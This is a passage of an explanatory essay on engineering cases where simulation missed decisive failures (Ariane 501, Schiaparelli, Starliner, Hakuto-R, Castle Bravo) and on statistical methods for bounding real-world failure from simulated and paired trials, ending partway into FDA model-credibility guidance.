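Robotics researchers can compare a simulator with hundreds of real trials because a robot that drops a cup can try again. In most of the cases below, engineers had one real attempt and learned only afterwards where their models were wrong.

Famous cases don't give a failure rate, because investigators write long reports about crashes but rarely about simulators that turned out to be right. Estimating one requires a complete list, such as the FAA's record of first launches. But individual cases can show how a thorough simulation programme missed something decisive, and whether anyone could have noticed in time.

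### Ariane 501: a missing component

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. Its guidance relied on two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's motion. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software in both units that was reused from Ariane 4.

One routine, needed only to align the units before lift-off, kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, running identical software, failed a fraction of a second later and sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated these as flight data and swivelled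 the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Engineers had run many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, in which the computer's commands move the simulated rocket and the rocket's motion feeds back to the computer. These simulations used much of the real equipment, but software models replaced the two inertial units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because the test signals could not match the units' precision and partly because the units were considered fully qualified by separate tests. But nobody had used Ariane 5's trajectory in those separate tests, and the project's partners had agreed to leave it out of the units' specification.

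The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but would have preferred a less accurate simulation that included the real units. A ground test that fed a unit the trajectory data already available would have exposed the fault. After the crash, investigators ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

### Schiaparelli: a parachute that behaved too well

Twenty years later, the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars after a similar omission. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises the inquiry. As the parachute inflated on 19 October 2016, the capsule swung faster than its motion sensor could measure. The sensor raised a warning flag, and until it cleared, the software assumed that the capsule was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. As a result, the software's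 estimate of the capsule's orientation was off by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.

The lander then calculated its altitude from a radar measurement of the distance to the ground:

altitude = distance × cos(angle from vertical)

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so the software converted a distance of 3.7 kilometres into an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres. Because that altitude was far below the surface, the software released the parachute and switched off the engines after three seconds. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres a second.

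ESA's team had run a Monte Carlo analysis of Schiaparelli's descent, as Dragonfly's engineers later did for their own craft. The parachute opened at about Mach 2.05, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07, but the parachute model left out the rapid changes in the canopy's area at such speeds. These changes alone could explain the violent swinging. NASA's wind-tunnel tests and earlier flights had already shown such behaviour, and its engineers had published their parachute models in 2013. After the crash, they simulated Schiaparelli's parachute with their own model, and many runs exceeded the sensor's limit.

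The inquiry also found that the team believed the warning flag would last 15 milliseconds. Nobody had measured this when accepting the sensor, or tested the sensor's behaviour beyond its limit after delivery. As with Ariane 501, the closed-loop tests did not include the real sensor. At 200 degrees a second, 15 milliseconds of false readings would add an error of only 3 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen writes that with such a short flag the landing would probably have succeeded, and the other root causes, including the bad parachute model, would probably never have come to light.

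### Starliner: tests that stopped too early

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first flight to orbit, without a crew, in December 2019. According to NASA, the capsule was meant to set its clock from the rocket during the final countdown, but a coding error made it read the time too early. After separating from the rocket, it carried out the wrong manoeuvres for that point in the mission. It missed the engine burn that would have put it on course for the International Space Station and had to return to Earth without docking.

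Boeing had tested the Starliner capsule's flight software and electronics together with the rocket's, but it ended the test when the two separated, shortly before the capsule's engine burn was due. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, told Aerospace America that a test running through the burn would have shown the capsule missing it. *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* (Weitering, 2020) reports that he split the mission into "chunks" because a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. The engineers expected to learn more from many short tests.

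That is a reasonable way to test each phase, but a chunk normally starts from conditions that engineers have set, such as a correct clock, so the tests miss an error that begins in one chunk and does its damage in the next. While the crew capsule was still in orbit, engineers searched the software and found a second error, which could have driven the discarded service module into the capsule. They corrected it before re-entry.

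The final review made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). They included an end-to-end test before every flight, which addresses only one kind of failure. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that NASA has since classified Starliner's first crewed flight, in 2024, as a mishap in its most severe category. NASA attributes the flight's problems to hardware failures, gaps in qualification, and poor leadership and culture.

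### Hakuto-R: a new landing site

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon in April 2023. As the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the lander's laser rangefinder measured the change correctly. The software rejected the reading because it differed too much from the software's own altitude estimate. According to ispace (2023), the lander had slowed almost to a hover and its estimated altitude was zero when it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending at less than 1 metre a second until it ran out of fuel.

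ispace had simulated the landing many times, but mostly for a different site. The original site was a plain with few craters. SpaceNews reports that ispace changed the site after the main design review in February 2021 to make the mission more valuable to the company and its customers. Mehta writes in *Moon Monday #129* that ispace made the final choice only a month before the December 2022 launch. The descent simulations already used real terrain data, and lunar maps showed the crater rim, so ispace could have found the problem by simulating the new route in enough detail.

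The filter that rejected the altitude was meant to protect the lander from a broken sensor. Schiaparelli's designers made a similar assumption. Their software detected that the radar and motion sensor disagreed, but they had planned only for a faulty radar. In both cases, engineers had decided in advance which measurement to doubt, and that measurement turned out to be accurate. Such a rule will look safe in simulations that include only the sensor faults engineers expected.

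ispace fixed the software, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports that the fixes worked on its second attempt. That lander crashed too, and ispace (2025) traced the cause to the rangefinder hardware.

### Castle Bravo: more fuel than expected

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The predicted yield was 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *66 years ago*). Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours and overexposed about 665 residents to radiation (Kunkle and Ristvet, *Castle Bravo*, 2013).

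Castle Bravo used a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, whereas an earlier American device had used liquid deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which readily produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error in the predicted yield to scientists' failure to realise how much the fuel would add. The usual explanation is that they expected the remaining lithium-7 to contribute little, but fast neutrons in the explosion turned some of it into tritium too.

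Existing data might have reduced the error, but they were incomplete. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes a paper published on the day of the test. That paper's estimate of the probability of one reaction that makes tritium from lithium-7 was about a seventh of the modern value, although the modern value may include other reactions. By July, Los Alamos had produced a new estimate, mostly from existing measurements. Scientists could perhaps have done this work earlier, but they would have needed a reason to think that lithium-7 mattered.

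### Sorting the failures

| Case | Main mechanism | What was missing | Could anyone have found it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | Component omitted | The real inertial units | Yes, by feeding them the planned trajectory |
| Schiaparelli | Environment wrong | Changes in the parachute's area | Yes, from NASA's tests and models |
| Hakuto-R | Conditions changed after validation | Terrain on the new route | Yes, from maps of the Moon |
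| Starliner | Integration untested | The step from launch to free flight | Yes, by continuing the same test |
| Castle Bravo | Physics unknown | Tritium from lithium-7 | Perhaps, by combining existing measurements |

These categories overlap. Ariane 5's engineers also reused software outside the conditions where it had been shown to work, and Schiaparelli's tests both omitted a real component and misrepresented the parachute. The physics in Bravo was neglected more than it was unknown.

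The table also makes the errors look easier to find than they were. Investigators know which omission caused the crash, while engineers before the flight face a long list of possible ones. The Ariane board acknowledged that reviews in such a programme successfully handle thousands of potential failures. Still, four of the five teams could have exposed the problem with data or equipment that already existed, which weakens any claim that it was unforeseeable in those cases.

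Repeating the original simulations would not have helped with any of these five problems, which need different remedies. Engineers can find an omitted component by listing every part that a model replaces and checking what other test covers it. Correcting a wrong model of the environment requires data from outside the project or a reviewer who has seen the real environment. After a late change, engineers need to compare the planned conditions with the validated ones again. Untested integration requires at least one continuous run. Unknown physics is the hardest to address because engineers can only leave a margin or keep people far enough away.

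### The first Shuttle flight: right enough

NASA first launched the space shuttle Columbia on 12 April 1981, with John Young and Robert Crippen aboard. No shuttle had flown to orbit before, with or without a crew. In 1977, astronauts had released a prototype from a Boeing 747 and glided it to the ground five times. Those flights tested the approach and landing, but for the launch and the hottest part of re-entry, NASA relied on engine firings, tens of thousands of hours of wind tunnel tests, and simulation.

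Engineers estimated how wrong the shuttle's aerodynamic predictions might be by comparing past predictions for other aircraft with how those aircraft behaved in flight. They then checked in simulation that the control system could cope with errors of that size. This amounts to using a reference class of past prediction errors rather than past vehicle failures.

Columbia landed safely two days later, but the flight revealed large errors in the predictions. During re-entry, the flap at the rear had to deflect roughly twice as far as predicted to keep the nose at the right angle, though it had enough travel to do so. Engineers would have had difficulty finding this error earlier because wind tunnels could not fully reproduce the hot, fast air that caused the extra deflection. At lift-off, the pressure wave from the booster rockets was much stronger than expected and pushed the same flap beyond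 its normal limits. Young later said that if the crew had known, they would have climbed to a safe height and ejected.

About thirty years later, NASA engineers used experience from the whole programme to re-estimate the risk of the early flights, and put the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew at roughly one in ten per flight. If that is right, the first flight was likely to succeed even though the risk was far higher than managers believed at the time. Its success is therefore good evidence that the margins were wide enough that day, but not that NASA understood the danger.

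### Curiosity: tested in pieces

Curiosity, a rover weighing about 900 kilograms, landed on Mars in August 2012. A capsule and then a parachute slowed it in the atmosphere, and a rocket-powered descent stage lowered it to the ground on nylon ropes. Nobody could rehearse the whole sequence on Earth, because Earth's gravity is more than twice as strong as that of Mars and its air is about a hundred times as dense.

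Engineers therefore tested the parts separately and combined them in simulation. They inflated full-size parachutes in a large wind tunnel, flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a fighter jet, fired the descent engines, and dropped a test rover onto hard surfaces. They used the results to model each part, with a range of values for every quantity that was still uncertain. Some tests also led to design changes. For example, NASA replaced the original heat-shield material after it failed in a jet of hot gas.

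One simulation then linked these models from atmospheric entry to touchdown. Engineers typically ran it about 8,000 times in each Monte Carlo analysis, varying the winds, air density, sensor errors, engine performance and other quantities. These analyses showed things that separate tests could not, such as whether thin air and a slow parachute together would leave the descent stage too little time or fuel. Engineers examined the worst runs, adjusted the design and ran the analysis again. Separately, they ran the flight software on copies of the real computers, with simulated sensor signals and deliberate faults.

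ESA used the same general method for Schiaparelli, and Tolker-Nielsen calls it state of the art. The inquiry also warns that "one mistake in any of the sub-models can ruin everything". According to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*, NASA's engineers had paid particular attention to how a capsule swings beneath its parachute when they worked on Curiosity. They also had earlier Mars landings to learn from. Curiosity's thousands of random runs were valuable because they used a good parachute model, which Schiaparelli's misleading runs lacked.

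The design also reduced how much the simulation had to get right. The descent stage lowered the rover at a slow, steady speed until its engines needed much less thrust. That drop showed that the ground was carrying the rover's weight, so engineers did not have to predict the exact moment of contact.

Curiosity landed about 2.4 kilometres from the centre of a target area roughly 20 kilometres long and 7 wide. The prediction was not perfect, though. One of the rover's wind sensors was found to be broken after landing, probably because stones thrown up by the engines had hit it.

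### Trinity: a first trial that could not fail

Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, some physicists worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller had raised the possibility in 1942. If the bomb heated the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. Nobody could safely test for this with smaller trials, since any trial that started the reaction would cause the catastrophe.

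The physicists compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

If the factor is above 1 at every temperature, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the calculation used a deliberately high estimate, and the energy losses still exceeded the gains. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the July 1945 test. They judged a runaway reaction unreasonable to expect, but wrote that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and deserved more work.

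In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this calculation with the one for Castle Bravo. American weapons scientists made two major calculations about thermonuclear reactions and got one badly wrong. Ord doubts that their calculations were reliable enough to stake humanity's future on, though he does not infer from this record a 50% chance of igniting the atmosphere.

The comparison is a fair warning about experts' confidence, but the two calculations were of different kinds. For Bravo, scientists needed to predict the actual yield, so underestimating one reaction was enough to make them wrong. For Trinity, they needed only an upper limit on the energy gained, which is easier to defend than a prediction. They assumed that nitrogen reacts about as readily as it possibly could, which largely protected them against underestimating a reaction. They were less protected against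 leaving out a process or misjudging how fast the air loses energy.

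## How many simulated successes are enough?

A record of simulated successes supports only an upper limit on the chance of failure. Before Trinity, physicists also settled for an upper limit, on the energy that fusion could add, because a limit was easier to defend than a prediction. Engineers can push the limit on failure as low as they like for the simulated system by running the simulator more often, but the limit for the real system depends mostly on how often somebody has checked the simulator against reality.

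### The rule of three

Suppose engineers simulate a landing n times and it never fails. If each run has the same failure probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

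According to the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. A hundred clean runs give a bound of about 3%, and a million give about 0.0003%. If all 8,000 runs in a typical Curiosity analysis had succeeded, the bound would have been about 0.04%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The 95% means that if the true failure probability p were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that p is below the bound, which would require an assumption about p made before the trials begin, like the one in the FAA's beta distribution for new rockets.

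The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the system will face. A thousand runs in light winds give no bound on the failure rate in strong winds. If engineers change the software after a failure, they have to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different program.

### Why another million runs barely help

A real attempt can fail in two ways. Either the simulator also fails under the same conditions, or the simulator passes and reality does not. Call the second case a miss. Then

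P(real failure) = P(both fail) + P(miss)

Both can fail only when the simulator fails, so P(both fail) cannot exceed P(simulated failure). Therefore

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(miss)

Simulated runs are enough to bound the first term. To bound the second, engineers need paired trials, in which they run the same conditions in the simulator and in reality and compare the outcomes. If they find no misses in m pairs, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/m. The table shows how the total changes.

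| Clean simulated runs | Pairs without a miss | Upper bound on real failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.033 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.030003 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 100 | 0.030000003 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.003003 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.000303 |

Increasing the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000 improves the bound by 0.027, which is 9,000 times the 0.000003 gained by going from a million simulated runs to a billion.

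Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. The total therefore holds with at least 90% confidence. For 95% confidence overall, engineers could use 97.5% for each bound, which replaces 3/n with about 3.7/n. With 100 pairs, the total is then about 0.037.

If the real system succeeded in all 100 pairs, the simulator has added nothing so far, because the real trials alone bound the failure probability at 3% with 95% confidence. The simulator becomes useful when some real trials fail and it predicts which ones. Suppose five of the hundred fail and the simulator predicted all five. The real trials alone then bound the failure probability at only about 10%. But if engineers go ahead only when the simulator predicts success, the bound on the chance that they go ahead and fail is still 3%.

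The other use is the important one for a first action. Because a first action has no real trials of its own, the pairs have to come from other actions, and engineers must argue that misses are no more common in the new case. A hundred clean pairs from Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the numerical overflow that occurred only at Ariane 5's speed.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggested a similar bound for any assumption in a reliability model. If assessors can't tell what happens when the assumption is false, they can suppose that the system always fails in that case, and add the probability that the assumption is false to their estimate of the failure probability. This is more pessimistic than counting misses, because a simulator can be wrong about many things without showing a real failure as a success.

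### Combining real and simulated trials

The bound uses only whether each trial passed or failed. Engineers can use paired trials more efficiently when estimating average performance, such as a robot's mean score or a car's usual distance from other vehicles.

Suppose a robot does well in 100 real trials, but the simulator gives it a higher score in those 100 conditions than in thousands of others. The real trials were probably easier than average, so engineers should lower their estimate. The method of control variates makes this correction:

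estimate = real average + β × (simulated average over extra runs − simulated average over the pairs)

The weight β depends on how closely the simulated and real results move together. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best weight, n pairs and k extra simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − r² × k/(k + n)) × variance of the real results

where r is the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, k/(k + n) approaches 1 and the variance falls by the factor 1 − r². The effect is the same as having more real trials:

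| Correlation r | 1 − r² | Real trials that 100 pairs are worth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | about 5,000 |

This r measures whether the simulator predicts how one policy's results vary from trial to trial. That is harder than predicting which policies have higher real success rates, which is what r measured in the robot comparisons described earlier. A simulator could rank ten policies perfectly without predicting which attempts a given policy will fail.

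Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, tested the method on real driving with a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle at intersections, using 138 pairs of real and simulated drives plus 781 extra simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%. Matching that precision with real drives alone would have taken about 807 drives. At that correlation, the formula allows a reduction of up to 99%, so more simulated drives would have reduced the variance further.

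For a four-legged robot trying to walk at a set speed, the correlation was only 0.07. With 200 pairs and 400 extra simulations, the variance fell by 0.3%. The researchers then used some of the pairs to train a program that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to about 0.6, but left fewer pairs for the estimate, and the total reduction in variance was about 6%.

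Prediction-powered inference is closely related to control variates. In its basic form it sets β to 1, so the estimate is the simulated average plus the average difference between real and simulated results in the pairs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a robot arm that picks up objects. The researchers had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, each with a digital copy, and repeatedly drew 60 at random as the pairs. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

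One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. With the 60 paired objects, it averaged 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, so the simulator underestimated the real average by 0.058. On 700 other simulated objects, the policy averaged 0.174. Adding 0.058 to that gives an estimate of about 0.23 for its real average.

They ran three comparisons between this method and real trials alone:

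| Policy and test | Extra simulations | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 700 | 0.70 | over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 2,100 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General policy, the three easier positions | 2,100 | −0.05 | none |

In the first comparison, the 90% confidence interval narrowed by 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16. The differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.054, against 0.104 for the real scores. That ratio of 0.52 is close to the 0.51 that 1 − r² predicts, and would ideally narrow the interval by 28%. The interval probably narrowed less because it is designed to be valid even for small samples. When Badithela and colleagues tried a standard control-variate interval on artificial data, it was sometimes narrower, but as they added simulations it contained the true average less often than it should have.

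In the third comparison, the general policy nearly always succeeded in reality, and the simulator could not predict the few failures. The differences had twice the variance of the real scores, so the correction added more noise than it removed. Setting β to about zero and ignoring the simulator would have been best.

More simulation did not overcome these limits. For the general policy with four positions, the benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations, and a check with up to 50,000 reached the same ceiling. The statistical guarantee requires the extra objects and the real ones to come from the same population, which was only approximately true here because the extra objects came from digital libraries.

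### Why the correction needs relevant real trials

Every one of these methods relies on the same identity:

real average = simulated average + average difference between real and simulated

Engineers can estimate the simulated average as precisely as they want by running more simulations, but they need pairs of simulated and real results to estimate the correction. With no pairs, n is zero, so the 1/n in the variance is undefined and there is no correction to apply. Even if the simulated average is 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, the real average could be anywhere on that scale.

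Engineers can use the average difference from another action, but this assumes that the simulator is wrong by the same amount for both. In the robot tests, the simulator's estimate was too low by 0.058 for the tomato policy and by 0.005 for the general policy at four positions. Applying the tomato policy's correction to the general policy would have made the estimate worse.

Paired simulated and real trials can miss rare failures. If a hundred pairs all agree, then by the rule of three the simulator could still be wrong in up to 3% of cases. A careless calculation would report a perfect simulator with no uncertainty, because every observed difference is zero. Luo and colleagues warn that their method covers average performance, not the rare, severe outcomes that matter most for safety. The method also assumes that both sets of trials are random samples of the conditions of interest, but test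 teams often seek out difficult ones.

### The older limits on proving high reliability

Engineers faced the same arithmetic long before they could simulate millions of trials. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Even at this rate, Littlewood and Strigini note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

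Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to observe a rare software failure in testing. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear on one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

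Butler and Finelli also identified an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs, because the test time depends on how many inputs the software must handle. Flight controls handle at least ten a second. If a system receives only one a month, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help much, because such systems usually need longer to process each input, and somebody has to check whether each answer is right.

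Simulation has since made the exception more common. A spacecraft lands once, but its engineers can simulate the landing thousands of times on many computers in parallel. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. Simulation has shrunk the first term of the bound above but not the second.

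Testing automated cars on real roads raises the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, an automated car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone was not a practical way to demonstrate safety.

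Car software is updated more often than once every twelve years. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same software version, so each significant update would in principle restart the count.

### What prior confidence can add

These calculations leave out what engineers knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis includes it by starting with a prior probability and updating it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a short test then adds little. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge, t hours without a failure give only a 50% chance of another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running a million more without one is about one in a thousand. For that chance to be 50% after the test, the observer must have put it at nearly 50% beforehand.

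Strong prior confidence can be legitimate, but it is easy to assume more than one knows. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, like the FAA's beta distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that few assessors can justify one. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience adds assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them when failures are rare.

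Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, requires the assessor to state only one belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car's fatality rate is no more than a hundredth of the human rate". Infinitely many curves fit that belief. The method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence, so the result holds whichever curve is right. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) contains an early version of the method.

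After n clean miles, the worst curve has only two points. It puts the 90% exactly at the engineers' goal, ε, and the other 10% just above the limit, p, that the car has to beat. These are the values that make a clean record least favourable to the car. If θ is the prior confidence, the final confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The terms e^(−εn) and e^(−pn) are the chances of n clean miles at each of the two rates. With the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the limit, and a hundredth of it as the goal, reaching 95% confidence takes:

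| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor with 90% prior confidence therefore needs only a quarter of the 275 million miles. This is a substantive reply to Kalra and Paddock, and the mileage could become practical for events less severe than deaths. But most of the assurance comes from the prior. As the last row shows, an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no driving at all, so the argument now depends on how they became confident.

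By Zhao and colleagues' theorem, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, far above the 435 million of the classical calculation. They also set a floor on the death rate, since no car can be safer than its tyres and other hardware allow, and mention one death per 10^15 miles as a possible value. The worst curve then puts the 90% at this floor. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the car belongs to the other 10%.

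Zhao and colleagues say the prior confidence can come from simulation, from verifying simple safety systems, or from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. But engineers who are only 80% sure that their simulator is valid cannot get 90% confidence from its results, unless they have other reasons to think the car is safe. They also count the evidence twice if they use the same simulated runs both to set the prior and to update it.

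Being cautious at each step does not guarantee a cautious answer either. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to interrupt an automated car's plan. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. They show that if the operating log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, even an assessor who tries to use the log conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The log may also depend on simulation, as Waymo's collision count did, and their model does not account for errors in that simulation.

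### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some actions could cause a disaster so severe that even a one-in-a-million chance of it matters. Nobody can run a million real trials of such an action, so the chance has to be estimated from theory and calculation. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that this estimate is the probability of disaster given that the argument behind it is sound. As with Dragonfly's landing, the overall probability is the chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens, plus the chance that the argument is unsound and disaster happens.

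Suppose a report calculates the risk of disaster as one in a billion. Its argument has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being unsound, and if it is unsound, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The risk of disaster from an unsound argument is therefore one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. If the scientists refined their calculation to one in a trillion, the total risk would still be about one in a million.

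Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds: the theory may be inadequate, the model may leave something out, or the calculation may contain a mistake. They support the figure of 1 in 1,000 with an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite hospital studies in which 1% to 2% of drug doses were wrong. These are loose comparisons for a physics calculation that many experts have checked, but the true figure would have to be thousands of times lower for such flaws not to undermine a one-in-a-billion estimate.

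Their main example is the particle collider. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, some people feared that it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. One influential paper put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

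The safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this using the ages of planets, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Experts had missed a serious gap, but repairing it did not reveal a danger. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of disaster when the argument is unsound.

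For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues asked how low that number would need to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the second term had to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster if it was unsound would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had yet justified a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about a physicist who spoke of a risk below 10^−40, because the chance of an error in the reasoning is far greater.

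One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. That is possible, but the true risk can be at most one in a billion below an estimate of one in a billion, and it could be far more than that above it. Another objection is that the same reasoning would rule out every action, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems equally likely to cause a disaster. This answer works for pencils, but people still have to judge which mechanisms are plausible enough to take seriously.

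The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Physicists gave three arguments that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless, each covering some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Established theory implies that the black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped, yet the Earth has survived. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

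The benefit depends on how independent the arguments are. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. If they instead share an assumption that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being false, that chance is about a hundred times higher. Two simulators built from the same wind-tunnel data can share an error in this way.

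## How should the bar change with the stakes and the chance to wait?

Physicists assembled three independent safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, but such arguments take time and money, and few decisions justify that many. To decide how much checking a simulation needs, regulators of medical devices start with the simulation's influence on the decision and the consequence of an error, two factors that the EU and NASA also use. Their method leaves out the choice between acting now and waiting to learn more, which decision theory includes.

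### Influence and consequence

For years, device makers and regulators did not agree on how much validation a model needed. According to Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues, this disagreement held back the use of simulation and led to V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found that manufacturers often gave no clear reason to trust their models, and it built on the standard in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). This guidance is not binding, and it covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms but not machine learning.

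A manufacturer begins with the question of interest, which has to be about the real world and fairly narrow. The FDA scientist Pathmanathan gives "Is the device safe?" as an example that is too broad (2024). A better question is whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst load its makers expect. The manufacturer then states the context of use, meaning the model's role in answering the question and the other evidence that will support the answer.

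Next comes model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and somebody is harmed. It has two parts:

- Model influence is how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with other evidence, such as laboratory, animal or clinical tests.
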